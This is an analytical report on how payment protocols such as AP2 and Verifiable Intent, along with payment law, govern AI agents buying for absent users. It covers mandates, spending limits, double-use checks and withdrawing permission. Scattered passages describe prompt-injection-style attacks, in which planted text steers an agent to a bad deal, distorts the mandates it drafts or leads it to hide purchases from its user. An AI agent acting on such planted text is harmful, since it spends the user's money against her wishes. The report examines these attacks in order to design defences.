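Verifiable Intent confirms that a key on the buyer's device signed the basket and payment details. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) goes further, presenting it as proof that a buyer who approved a purchase in person was present and agreed to both. How strongly a signature shows that she was present depends on how her device guards the key, and the specification leaves key setup and management to others. A phone that asks for a fingerprint each time gives better evidence than one that stays unlocked.

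Even a valid signature covers only what the screen displayed. AP2's list of threats includes "manipulated discovery", in which planted text leads the agent to a malicious product or a bad deal. Suppose such text steers the agent to a shop that charges $199 for the shoe when another shop sells it for $150. The first shop made the offer, the buyer approved it, and every check in the flow passes. But the buyer saw only that shop's basket, and if the agent told her in the chat that $199 was the best price available, neither mandate includes that statement.

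AP2 relies on the shop's signature to protect the integrity of the offer and on enforced limits to cap the damage. The signature shows who made the offer, but a shop can sign a false one, such as a counterfeit shoe described as real. A buyer who approves an exact basket may have set no limits beforehand, so her main safeguard is her own reading of the screen, and people who approve many requests tend to read them less carefully. The signed records would help her in a dispute if the shop sent the wrong size, but they would work against her if she complained that the agent had chosen badly.

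### Strong customer authentication

European payment law required customers to approve specific payments well before agents could shop. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) introduced *strong customer authentication*. Chambers' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* describes this as a check that uses two or more independent factors. The factors come from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone), or something she is (such as a fingerprint).

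For online payments, the rules also require *dynamic linking*. The customer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and her authentication produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. A fraudster who intercepts an approval for $199 to the shoe shop cannot use it to send $1,990 somewhere else.

AP2's payment mandate contains both the amount and the payee, and its hash extends the approval to the goods, which dynamic linking does not require. This does not make an AP2 signature strong customer authentication in law. Under EU and UK rules, the payment service provider must authenticate a user who initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). A fingerprint that an agent company collects on its own screen does not by itself fulfil the bank's duty. The bank can run its own check through 3-D Secure, but the user then gets a second prompt. Mastercard does not claim that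 Verifiable Intent satisfies PSD2.

Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share a record of what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Without access to that record, the issuing bank can authenticate the buyer but can't compare the payment with her instructions. EMVCo is developing a way for merchants, issuers and networks to look it up.

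### European and British rules on advance limits

Dynamic linking suits a buyer who approves $199 to a named shop, but it fits poorly with the sleeping buyer, who approved a ceiling of $200 before any exact amount existed. A *merchant-initiated transaction*, such as a gym collecting its monthly fee from a stored card, might avoid this problem. The customer authenticates only when she sets up the arrangement, not for each payment.

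The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation would probably close that route to most agents. Berryman (2026), a payments practitioner, analyzes the text that the Council of the EU has adopted in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, and argues that a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself, so the merchant did not initiate it. The text also requires the customer to give her mandate to the merchant, under an agreement between them, but a customer who uses an agent typically gives the mandate to the agent. An agent can label its purchase in a 3-D Secure message, but the label records only what the sender calls the payment and does not affect the legal test.

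The argument about who triggered the payment is open to some doubt in the overnight case, because the agent picks the moment while the buyer is asleep. The argument about the mandate is stronger, because AP2's open mandate is tied to the agent's key, and the shop, though named as an allowed seller, has agreed nothing with the buyer in advance.

If Berryman is right, the buyer could still give a standing mandate to the shop itself, with strong authentication if she sets it up online through her payment provider. That would work for a weekly grocery order, but it is a poor way to buy one pair of shoes from a shop she may never use again. Without a mandate, she would have to authenticate the payment at three in the morning unless an exemption applied. Current EU rules exempt remote payments of up to €30, which is too low for the shoes. They also exempt some larger payments that a provider's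 analysis rates as low risk, and this exemption might apply.

None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman (2026), *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The regulation's measures will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a news agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so none will apply before 2028. Until then, PSD2 applies, which does not define merchant-initiated transactions.

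Britain has left the question more open. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use by agents. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Separately, the government has committed to start revoking the detailed authentication rules so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write rules based on outcomes. It cites a review that credited the existing standards with reducing fraud but found they also burdened customers.

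Lawyers expect the changes to be substantial. Pinsent Masons considers the present requirements poorly suited to agents that make many transactions for a consumer, and expects new rules on consent. Osborne Clarke, writing about agentic payments more generally, favours letting agents act within limits, with monitoring and ways to stop a payment or bring the customer back into the decision.

The FCA plans a framework that covers agents' identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In its November guidance, it tells firms to work out what consents are in place and what an agent may do, and to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The guidance neither approves nor forbids payments made under limits set in advance. For now,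 a British bank that receives the three-in-the-morning payment has to decide for itself whether to accept it, and estimate what it will owe if the buyer says she never agreed.

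## Approving limits in advance

The sleeping shoe buyer approves limits, because the shop hasn't yet written an exact order for her to approve when she goes to bed. Under AP2 she signs two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the money, and her agent completes the purchase within them. This works well when she can state what she wants as product codes, sellers and amounts, but much of what people want from a purchase doesn't fit that form.

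### From open mandate to payment

The agent drafts both open mandates once she has explained the task. The trusted surface shows them to her and signs them if she agrees. Each contains a list of *constraints*, which are limits that a computer can check, such as a maximum amount. Each also contains the agent's public key and, normally, an expiry time.

A closed mandate covers one order, so a thief can do little with a stolen copy. An open mandate isn't yet tied to an order, so without further protection anyone who copied it could buy things with it. AP2 therefore requires every open mandate to include the agent's public key, and a verifier accepts a purchase only if it was signed with the matching secret key. This stops outsiders from using a copied mandate, but it doesn't restrain the agent. AP2 suggests, but doesn't require, that ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed,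 so that the model can't use the key freely if it makes an error.

When the shoe goes on sale, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The shop signs an order for one pair.
2. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate with a hash of that order, and a closed payment mandate with the same hash, the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The agent signs both with its own key. Each closed mandate also includes a hash of the open mandate behind it, so nobody can pair it with a more generous one.
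4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet provider, which compares them and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which makes its own comparison and asks its processor to collect the money.

Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the verifier checks the chain of signatures from the buyer's approval to the agent's. It confirms that the closed mandate repeats unchanged any value the open mandate already fixed, which could include the buyer's card. Then it tests every constraint.

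### What the limits can cover

The standard vocabulary is small. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight.

| Constraint | What it limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Which shops may sell to her | Shop |
| Line items | Which products, and how many of each | Shop |
| Amount range | Currency, maximum and (optionally) minimum | Wallet provider, and card network if involved |
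| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | Same |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use | Same |
| Allowed payment initiation services | Which companies may start a bank payment for her | Same |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest date of payment | Same |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Payment processor, using a hash from the shop |
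| Recurrence and budget (two constraints) | Repeated payments and their total | Wallet provider, and card network if involved |

AP2's security rules require the reference in every open payment mandate. The other constraints, including the maximum amount, are optional, so a buyer could sign a permission with no ceiling.

A mandate can list more than any one shop needs to see. If the buyer would take the shoe from any of three shops, her agent shows each shop that shop's entry and only hashes of the others. A shop must treat a hidden entry as absent, so an agent that hides too much can have its purchases refused but cannot widen its own permission.

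Even a simple limit can be misread when it is written into software. AP2 expresses amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so the $200 ceiling appears in the file as 20000. But the documentation's example of an amount range has a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. A developer who copied that format and wrote 200.00 might create a two-dollar ceiling. A wallet provider that read 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times the limit the buyer signed.

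### Matching a cart to a list

Checking an amount takes one comparison, but checking the line items can be harder. In AP2's example, a buyer wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. The mandate's shoe entry accepts two product codes and its sock entry accepts one, and the shop has to check whether a cart fills both entries exactly.

Suppose entry i asks for q_i units, and the cart holds c_j units of product j. The shop looks for whole numbers x_ij, the units of product j that it counts towards entry i, which satisfy three conditions:

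- x_ij is zero unless entry i accepts product j.
- For every entry i, the x_ij add up to q_i, so the buyer gets everything she asked for.
- For every product j, the x_ij add up to c_j, so the cart contains nothing else.

AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard method in which units are treated like water flowing through pipes. A source feeds each entry through a pipe of capacity q_i. Pipes run from each entry to every product it accepts, and each product drains through a pipe of capacity c_j. The cart passes if the largest possible flow equals both the number of units she requested and the number in the cart. If the cart holds a red pair and the socks, all three numbers are two. Adding a blue pair leaves the flow at two but brings the cart to three units, so the shop must reject it.

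A simpler program that matched products to entries in order could reject a valid cart. Suppose one entry accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the cart has one pair of each. The program might match the red pair to the first entry, then reject the cart because the second entry doesn't accept blue. The flow method matches the blue pair to the first entry and the red pair to the second.

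The exact match has awkward effects. A buyer can't ask for "some socks", because the entry needs a quantity. If the shop adds a free keyring as a separate line, the cart fails. A buyer also can't use one mandate to get the shoes in one order and the socks in another. AP2 leaves split orders for future constraints, because splitting a mandate raises the risk of duplicate orders.

### The overnight shoe, with four changes

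In AP2's sample files, the open checkout mandate allows one unit of a single product code from a seller named Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200, only to Demo Merchant, and refers to the checkout mandate. Both expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish, which would be longer than an hour for an overnight release.

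The shop's order is for one pair at $199. The shop confirms that it is on the list and that the product and quantity match. The wallet provider confirms that the amount, currency and payee are within the limits, and the processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order. The purchase then goes through. The sample doesn't restrict which card is used, so the agent could have used any card that the wallet would release.

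If the price is $205, the order still satisfies the checkout limits, because they don't cover price. But the wallet provider must refuse to issue a token, and without one the shop doesn't get paid.

Two pairs at $199 each would also break the ceiling. In a half-price sale, however, two pairs would cost $199. The wallet provider would see an acceptable amount going to an acceptable payee and issue the token. Only the shop can see that the order has one pair too many, and it must reject the mandate. This is a weakness in the design, because the shop profits from the extra sale it is responsible for stopping. If the shop skipped the check, anyone who later held the checkout mandates could repeat the comparison and find the error, but by then the buyer would have two pairs of shoes and would have to dispute the order.

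Two checks can block a purchase from an unlisted seller. An honest seller would see that it isn't among the allowed merchants and refuse the order. If the seller accepted the order anyway, the wallet provider would see that the payee is wrong and withhold the token. The wallet provider can make this check only because the sample names the seller in both mandates.

Finally, suppose the buyer insists on 30-day returns and her agent's maker has invented a constraint for this. AP2 permits new constraints if the maker gives each one a unique name, a schema and a rule for evaluating it. But AP2 also requires verifiers to count any constraint they don't recognise as failed, so a shop that doesn't recognise this one returns an error even if it offers 30-day returns. The error may bring the buyer back to approve the order herself.

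The rule is still right, because if shops could ignore constraints they didn't recognise, a shop could avoid an inconvenient limit by never implementing it. But every unusual limit reduces the number of shops that can sell to her, which gives agent companies a reason to stay with the standard list.

### What passes although the buyer would object

None of the standard constraints covers returns, so final-sale shoes would pass every check. A pair that takes six weeks to arrive would also pass, because the execution date limits only when the payment is made.

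A returns constraint is easy enough to write, but shops would also have to publish terms that software can test against it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four large merchants do. For each merchant, the study specified one concrete purchase with a firm budget and a refund or cancellation condition, then checked whether the merchant's published terms settled every point.

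They could not confirm a suitable offer at any of the four merchants. An airline's total fare was within the budget, but the airline promised on one page that buyers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty and said on another that part of the fare was not refundable. A hotel gave its cancellation terms only in the reservation confirmation, which a guest receives after booking. A resort stated its cancellation rule exactly, but the rule did not suit this buyer, so an agent could safely have declined. Software can handle "no refunds" much more easily than "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply". To make its refund terms clear, a merchant has to state the deadline, the fee, the exceptions and how it pays the refund.

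Four merchants are a very small sample, and the single AI assistant that judged them had also helped write the rubric. The same study then applied fixed rules to 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers. Only 18 published enough information on their pages to work out the full price, including tax and shipping. Most of the clear failures were due to tax. The true number may be higher than 18, because an audit agreed with only 62% of the verdicts it sampled on prices and terms, and most of the errors made shops look worse than they were.

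AP2 largely enforces the budget. The wallet provider compares the ceiling with the final amount, after tax and shipping, so a vague product page can't push the payment above $200. Refund terms have no comparable check. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues read merchants' web pages but did not test the data a shop sends through a protocol such as UCP, which might be more precise. But until shops state their refund terms in a testable form, a returns constraint would mostly produce refusals.

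### Good seats

AP2's documentation gives two examples of what an absent buyer might ask for. One is to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which can be written almost fully as a product code and an amount range. The other is to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, spend no more than $1,000, and "make sure we're close to the main stage".

The mandate can easily specify the number of tickets and the price ceiling, but it has no constraint for closeness to the stage. If the venue has published a seating plan with a code for each block, the agent could list the blocks it considers close. The buyer would then have a definite list to approve, though it would reflect the agent's idea of "close". If the codes don't exist until the sale opens, the agent may have to write a mandate for any two tickets, which would allow seats in the back row. AP2 provides for such cases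 by letting a merchant ask the buyer to return when a request doesn't name a specific product, but tickets that sell out in minutes may be gone before the buyer responds.

She presumably also wants the two seats next to each other. The line-item constraint counts units but cannot express a relation between them, so one seat at each end of the block would pass.

*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) distinguishes hard requirements from tastes that a customer may revise. In the paper's fashion-shopping prototype, a customer marks "animal-free" as a hard requirement and Japanese-inspired tailoring as a taste. A product that fails a hard requirement is excluded, however well it scores on anything else. The paper reports no user results yet, but the distinction suits open mandates. A requirement belongs in a constraint if software can test it,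 while a taste can guide the search without being presented as enforceable. Some hard requirements can't be tested, however. The concertgoer may care more about the view than about saving the last hundred dollars, but the format can express only the spending limit.

### The agent writes what she signs

The agent translates the buyer's wish into limits before anyone signs. AP2 leaves the method out of its scope, but it requires the agent to repeat back what it understood and the trusted surface to show the buyer the result. These steps give her a chance to catch a mistake, but they don't guarantee that the translation is correct.

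If she asks for a women's 9 and the agent records the code for a men's 9, the shop will enforce the men's 9. She could easily miss the error. In the sample mandate, the size appears in the product code but not in the title, which reads only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the approval screen displayed the title but not the code, she could approve the shoe without seeing its size.

The buyer's signature on an open mandate proves that she approved the limits, but the limits are a model's interpretation of what she said. AP2's documentation is therefore only half right when it says, in answer to a question about agents that hallucinate, that transactions rest on signed proof of intent instead of a model's interpretation. Khan and colleagues cite a red-team analysis of AP2 by Debi and colleagues (2026), which found that an attacker can influence how an agent reasons and drafts a mandate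 while the cryptography still works correctly. The main defence is then the buyer's own reading of the mandate before she signs it.

### Verifiable Intent's autonomous mode

Mastercard's specification handles absent buyers in much the same way. Its example is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The buyer's device signs the limits, which include the agent's key. The agent later signs the final values in two parts. The payment part goes to the card network and the order part goes to the merchant, and matching hashes link the two.

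According to Mastercard, the signed limits last between 24 hours and 30 days and the agent's final signature lasts about five minutes, which differs from the lifetimes in AP2's sample. A day is long enough for the overnight shoe purchase, and a month suits an agent that waits for a price to fall, but a badly drafted permission can also stay in force for a month.

Mastercard is more explicit than AP2 about how little a verifier can enforce. It says verifiers check the amount, payee and merchant, while the fields for brand, colour and size only provide context. A racket with the wrong grip size could therefore pass. AP2 can enforce a size when each size has its own product code, as the sample shoe does, and Verifiable Intent's list of allowed items might achieve the same. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that a merchant can see enough in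 this mode to judge whether to ask for further confirmation in less certain cases.

Verifiable Intent's constraints cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, proposes another family of constraints, named "environment". The draft sets rules for adding constraints to it but doesn't specify any in detail, so buyers don't yet have any new constraints to sign.

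### What a bounded loss is worth

According to AP2, enforced constraints keep the worst-case financial and logical impacts "strictly bounded" even if planted text manipulates discovery and steers the agent to a bad deal.

Approving limits in advance works well for the shoe. If the limits are right and the agent can use the approval only once, the worst outcome with a listed shop that fills the order is roughly that the buyer pays $200 for the correct shoe, receives it late and can't return it. Many people would accept that for a chance at a limited edition. The buyer also doesn't have to trust her agent to stay within the limits, because the shop and the wallet provider enforce them.

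The same guarantee protects the concertgoer much less. At worst, she pays $1,000 for two separate seats with a poor view, which is most of what she was trying to avoid. She could list exact seats in the mandate, but then the agent will often buy nothing. Signed limits protect a buyer least when she can't specify the product beforehand, which is also when agents are most useful.

The bound also applies to each mandate separately. A page that steered 10,000 agents into a bad $199 purchase could take nearly $2 million without exceeding any buyer's limits. Each buyer's wallet provider might see nothing unusual.

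Kaushik says banks, regulators and dispute handlers will ask what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. Open mandates can provide the records needed to answer all three questions. But a buyer with a final-sale shoe may complain that she never wanted this purchase. Her signature on the mandate limits her loss, but it also weakens her case because the same records show that she authorised the purchase.

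On balance, the objection is a reason to use open mandates selectively rather than reject them. They suit a known product from a known shop, at a price the buyer can afford to lose. If a purchase depends on quality or the terms of sale, the spending limit should be low enough that a poor choice is tolerable, or the buyer should see the order first. Mastercard calls the translation of delegated intent into enforceable constraints "the decisive challenge", and reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. A trusted surface could at least list, next to the limits, what they leave open, for example "This approval does not cover returns or delivery time." AP2 doesn't require such a notice, and an agent company that wants the sale to go through has little incentive to add one.

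## Keeping count, giving notice and withdrawing permission

The $200 ceiling on the gold sneaker limits the buyer's loss only if her agent can't use the permission more than once. A verifier can check a price against the ceiling by looking at a single order, but somebody has to keep a record of earlier orders to know whether the permission has already been used. If a permission covers many purchases, somebody also has to add them up.

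PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the agent shops at four stores in one month:

| Store | What the store sees | Total so far | Within $300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | $70 | $70 | Yes |
| Farm shop | $85 | $155 | Yes |
| Online grocer | $90 | $245 | Yes |
| Wholesaler | $80 | $325 | No |

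The wholesaler receives a valid $80 order from an agent with a working card and can't know about the other three orders. A limit of $100 per purchase wouldn't help either, because each of the four orders is below it.

### AP2's budget and recurrence constraints

AP2's budget constraint sets a maximum and a currency. The verifier adds each new payment to what the agent has already spent under the mandate, and approves the payment only if the total is within the maximum. The wholesaler's order would bring the total to $325 ($245 + $80), so the verifier must refuse it. A recurrence constraint, used with the budget, sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate (from "on demand" to "annually") and, optionally, how many times.

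Even together, these settings don't give the buyer a monthly limit, because the budget never resets. If she signs a year's permission for $3,600, the agent can spend it all in January. Setting the frequency to "monthly" doesn't help, since that allows only one purchase a month. Her best option is probably to sign a new on-demand mandate each month, with a $300 budget, that expires at month's end. She could instead allow four weekly purchases of up to $75, but then a $90 order would fail even in a month when she had spent very little.

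Several details could also confuse developers. AP2 doesn't specify whether purchases on 31 January and 1 February are far enough apart to count as monthly. It measures the gap from the previous time the agent presented the mandate, so an attempt that a store refused might count as that week's purchase. The sample budget is written as 1000.00, which could cause the same confusion between dollars and cents as the sample amount range. The budget rule adds each approved payment to the total but doesn't cover refunds, so returning the $90 order might not restore any of her budget.

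Groceries pose a further problem because the basket changes. Each open payment mandate refers to one open checkout mandate, and the cart must match the standard list of items exactly. The buyer can therefore either order the same basket every time or leave out the list. If she leaves it out, the agent may spend her $300 grocery budget on anything the permitted stores sell, including whisky.

### Using one permission twice

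Suppose planted text leads the shoe buyer's agent to buy a second pair. The agent signs two closed mandates under the same open mandate, each for one pair at $199, and each order looks fine by itself. AP2 tries to prevent this by forbidding an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. If the first order succeeds, there is no rejection, so the agent must stop. If the connection drops and no receipt arrives, the agent must wait, even though the shoe may sell out while it waits.

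Read literally, the rule would also ban repeat grocery orders, because a successful order never produces a rejection. AP2's general authorisation model suggests a more sensible reading, in which the agent stores the receipt after each success and narrows the open mandate, "often preventing future presentations entirely". The shoe permission would be used up, while the grocery permission would shrink from $300 to $230 after a first order of $70. The payment specification should state this exception explicitly.

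The agent is mainly responsible for preventing double use. Within the agent, the job belongs to the ordinary code that the agent company or a contractor runs around the language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assigns it to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which would mean the model, but this is almost certainly a drafting error. The same page treats every model as a potential attacker and requires protection against a model that tampers with receipts. The main specification also requires deterministic code for validation, and AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having such code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

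Wallet providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens already issued, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It is reasonable to expect more of the wallet provider because it receives both mandates and is often independent of the agent company.

An honest agent sometimes needs a second mandate, for example when the shop adds shipping to the order. But the wallet provider could cancel the first token before issuing another, and refuse to issue another if the shop has already charged the first.

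### Which party sees every purchase

Budgets give more of the work to the wallet provider, which must evaluate every payment constraint and therefore keep the running total. This works well if all four grocery orders go through one wallet. If the mandate allows cards from two wallets, the agent might pay the supermarket and the online grocer from one ($160) and the farm shop and the wholesaler from the other ($165). Each wallet would approve its two payments, and the buyer would spend $325 in total. A card network that handled all four payments and checked the mandates could catch this, but the two cards may belong to different networks.

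Even a single wallet can miscount if two orders arrive at once. Suppose the agent has spent $155 and submits the $90 and $80 orders at the same moment. Two of the wallet's servers read the $155 total. One adds $90 to get $245, the other adds $80 to get $235, and both approve, although the two orders together bring the total to $325. To prevent this, the wallet has to check the total and reserve the money in one step, then release the reservation if the store never charges.

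Dakota, a payments company, takes a similar approach to scheduled payments, according to its API documentation. A payment due next month already counts against next month's budget because the money for it has been set aside. Dakota also distinguishes a cap for each payee from a cap on the agent's total spending. If each of the four stores had only its own $100 cap, the agent could spend $400, and a fifth store would raise that to $500. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee to a mandate that has no overall cap.

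### A test of single-use checks

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) propose a checkpoint between agents and merchants. They were concerned about ordinary software behaviour as well as attacks. An agent can submit the same mandate twice when it retries a failed request or runs tasks in parallel, and an engineer can do the same by replaying an old request while debugging.

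The checkpoint first verifies the signature and the mandate's age. It then computes a hash of the context, such as the task, agent and merchant, and compares it with the hash in the mandate. Finally, it checks a register for the mandate's one-time number. If the number is already there, the checkpoint rejects the request; otherwise, it records the number. Checking and recording happen as a single operation, so two copies of the same mandate submitted at the same time can't both pass.

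The team built the checkpoint in Python and tested it with simulated agents and a mock merchant. They compared it with a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates, using three attacks: repeating a mandate in the same context, reusing it in another context, and redirecting it. The simpler verifier stopped none, and the full checkpoint stopped all three with no false alarms. The register alone stopped only the repeats, and the context check alone stopped only the other two attacks.

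At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a breakdown of the time, the signature check, which any verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds. The register added about 1 millisecond and the context check 0.2, so delay is a poor reason for a wallet provider not to look for repeats.

The perfect score is unsurprising, because a fixed rule against repeats will stop every repeat in a simulation. The simpler verifier was also easy to outperform. The paper dates from February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2, which requires verifiers to match the payment to the order and check the payee against any limits in the mandate. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoint can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. Such an agent could probably sign a second closed mandate with a new one-time number and pass the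 check.

The checkpoint also deletes each number after 60 seconds. This keeps the register small (about 12 megabytes at its peak in the tests), but the register can't track a monthly budget, which needs a record that lasts as long as the permission does. Storing one total per mandate takes little space, so the harder problem is deciding who holds the total when several companies need it.

### EMVCo's Intent Services

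On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) proposed a shared layer for card payments called *Intent Services*. Payment companies could use it to register what a consumer had authorised, then look up and manage that authorisation before, during and after a transaction. According to Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments*, companies need to know whether an authorisation is still valid and how much of it the agent has used. The draft framework was open for comment until the end of September.

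In the grocery example, the wallet provider might register the $300 limit, and each approved payment would reduce what was left. When the wholesaler's $80 order arrived, the bank could look up the record, find $55 remaining and decline. This would work even if the buyer used two wallets, as long as both reported to the same record. EMVCo presents the service as a complement to signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent. A signature can prove that the buyer set a $300 limit on the first of the month, but not how much of it remains on the twentieth.

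A shared record reduces privacy. AP2 deliberately keeps the shopping list from the wallet provider, whereas a central register of instructions could reveal that someone has a standing order for medicine or baby formula. A more private version could store only a mandate's hash, its status and the remaining amount, and return "yes" or "no" when a bank asks whether $80 is available. That would be enough for budgets, though a bank handling a dispute might want the full instruction. EMVCo's draft provides for authorised retrieval, so privacy would depend largely on who is authorised to retrieve which fields.

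If banks came to rely on the service, the card networks that own EMVCo would have considerable influence over which agents could hold a standing permission. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) lists the owners as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. The service would also cover only cards, so an agent that spent part of the budget in stablecoins could still exceed $300. Someone would also have to decide whether to approve payments when the register is offline. Declining them all could leave a household without groceries, while approving them would leave the limit unenforced.

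For most households, a single wallet or card with its own monthly cap seems better than shared state. The provider already sees the payments, so it can count them without telling anyone else. Shared state is more useful for people who want one limit across several cards, or who need banks and merchants to learn when an instruction changes.

Early reactions to EMVCo's effort were cautious. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), Cliff Gray of Lakeland Scientific said that giving AI purchasing authority deserved "tremendous caution" and hoped EMVCo would exercise it. Eric Grover, a payments consultant at Intrepid Ventures, welcomed the effort but called consensus among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

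Nine days after EMVCo's draft, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint framework for recognising trusted agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). The framework addresses a different problem, since the wholesaler could know which agent placed the $80 order and still not know about the other $245. In October, PYMNTS reported that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

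### Advance notice in India and period limits in Britain

Banks already manage standing permissions for subscriptions and bills. India's rules on notice are unusually strict. Under the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) 2019 e-mandate framework, a customer authenticates with an extra factor when she registers a recurring payment, and sets a maximum if the amount will vary. At least 24 hours before each debit, her bank must tell her the merchant, amount, date and reason. She can opt out of that debit or the whole arrangement. The bank notifies her again after the payment.

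Payments above a threshold need fresh authentication each time. The Reserve Bank of India raised the general threshold to ₹15,000 (less than $200) in June 2022, and in December 2023 raised it to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

Agent protocols could usefully copy the rule that the bank sends the notice, because a hijacked shopping agent can hide a purchase from its user but can't easily suppress a message from her bank. The thresholds would protect the grocery budget less because they apply to each payment separately. Four ₹10,000 debits at different merchants would total ₹40,000 without triggering extra authentication.

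Advance notice also works only for purchases that somebody can predict a day ahead, so it suits a weekly grocery order but not the overnight shoe purchase. The RBI had a similar problem with toll tags that top up automatically when the balance runs low, and in August 2024 it waived the 24-hour notice for them. A reasonable compromise for agents would be to give advance notice of regular purchases and immediate notice of the rest, while there is still time to cancel before the goods ship.

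Britain's *variable recurring payments* have a better system for tracking spending. A customer authorises a payment company to take money from her bank account within set limits. These include a maximum for each payment and a total for each period, such as a week or a month. Her bank holds the limits and refuses any payment that would exceed them. The open banking standard also specifies when a period begins. A monthly limit can run from the day she consents or follow the calendar, in which case the limit for a partial first month is reduced proportionately. AP2's budget does not reset each period and is less precisely defined.

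The Competition and Markets Authority required Britain's largest banks to offer these payments for "sweeping", which moves money between a person's own accounts. The industry has since worked on a commercial version for paying businesses. The bank can count the payments reliably because they all leave the same account, but a permission normally names one recipient. A buyer who uses four grocery stores would need four permissions, each with its own limit, and would again have no single $300 cap.

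### Withdrawing permission

Suppose the grocery buyer changes her mind on the tenth of the month, after her agent has spent $155, and presses "cancel" in the agent's app. If the app deletes the mandate and its code signs nothing more, the permission ends at once. But if an attacker controls the app or has copied the agent's key, someone else must refuse the payments.

AP2's verification steps don't check whether the buyer has withdrawn permission. However, the credential format it uses has an optional field that can point to a status record, and AP2 allows developers to include such fields. A wallet provider could then check the mandate's status before issuing a token. How quickly a withdrawal took effect would depend on how often each verifier refreshed its copy of the record. A verifier that refreshed its copy hourly might accept a cancelled mandate for almost an hour.

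BIAN, a banking standards network, argues in its *Agent Governance Protocol* that under AP2's first version, removing an agent from the list of approved agents meant manually updating every payment processor. BIAN is promoting its own protocol as the remedy and misdates AP2's release, so its account deserves some caution, but the difficulty is real. The more companies that keep their own list, the longer the slowest to update can continue to accept payments from a removed agent.

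Older payment systems communicate the end of a permission in different ways. PayPal's *Mandate Management API Integration* lets a merchant revoke a bank mandate for future payments. Trustly's *Mandate notifications* describes a message sent to the merchant when a direct debit mandate changes or ends. The message goes to a web address the merchant gave when it set up the mandate, and Trustly warns that this address has to keep working for a long time. A merchant that has replaced its website could easily miss a cancellation if the old address no longer works.

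The wallet provider is the best place to stop an agent's purchases, because a card payment under AP2 needs the provider's token. The buyer shouldn't have to contact four stores. If the provider stops issuing tokens, the agent can still fill carts but can't pay for them. Freezing the card would also work, though it might interrupt the buyer's other payments.

The effect of withdrawing permission during a purchase depends on how far the purchase has gone. If the agent has only filled a cart, withdrawal can stop the order. If the wallet has issued a token that the store hasn't used, the wallet can try to cancel it. Once the store has accepted the order, withdrawal doesn't by itself cancel the sale, and the buyer has to ask for a cancellation or refund. India's 2019 rules made a similar exception for debits already being processed when a customer withdrew her e-mandate. An app should therefore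 show which orders withdrawal will stop, because a plain "permission withdrawn" message could mislead someone whose groceries are already on the way.

Short expiry partly replaces this messaging, since every verifier can read the date in the mandate. If the buyer's withdrawal on the tenth never gets through, a monthly mandate with a $300 budget exposes her to at most another $145, and only until the end of the month. A yearly mandate with a $3,600 budget would expose her to as much as $3,445. These figures assume the wallet keeps count correctly. Expiry also depends on accurate clocks, although Lan and colleagues suggest a tolerance of about five seconds would cover small differences.

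The sooner mandates expire, the more often the user must be asked for approval. For groceries alone, monthly mandates require twelve requests a year and weekly ones require fifty-two. A month seems about right for groceries, while a one-off purchase like the shoe needs only a night. For mandates longer than a month, a live status check is worth the extra work.

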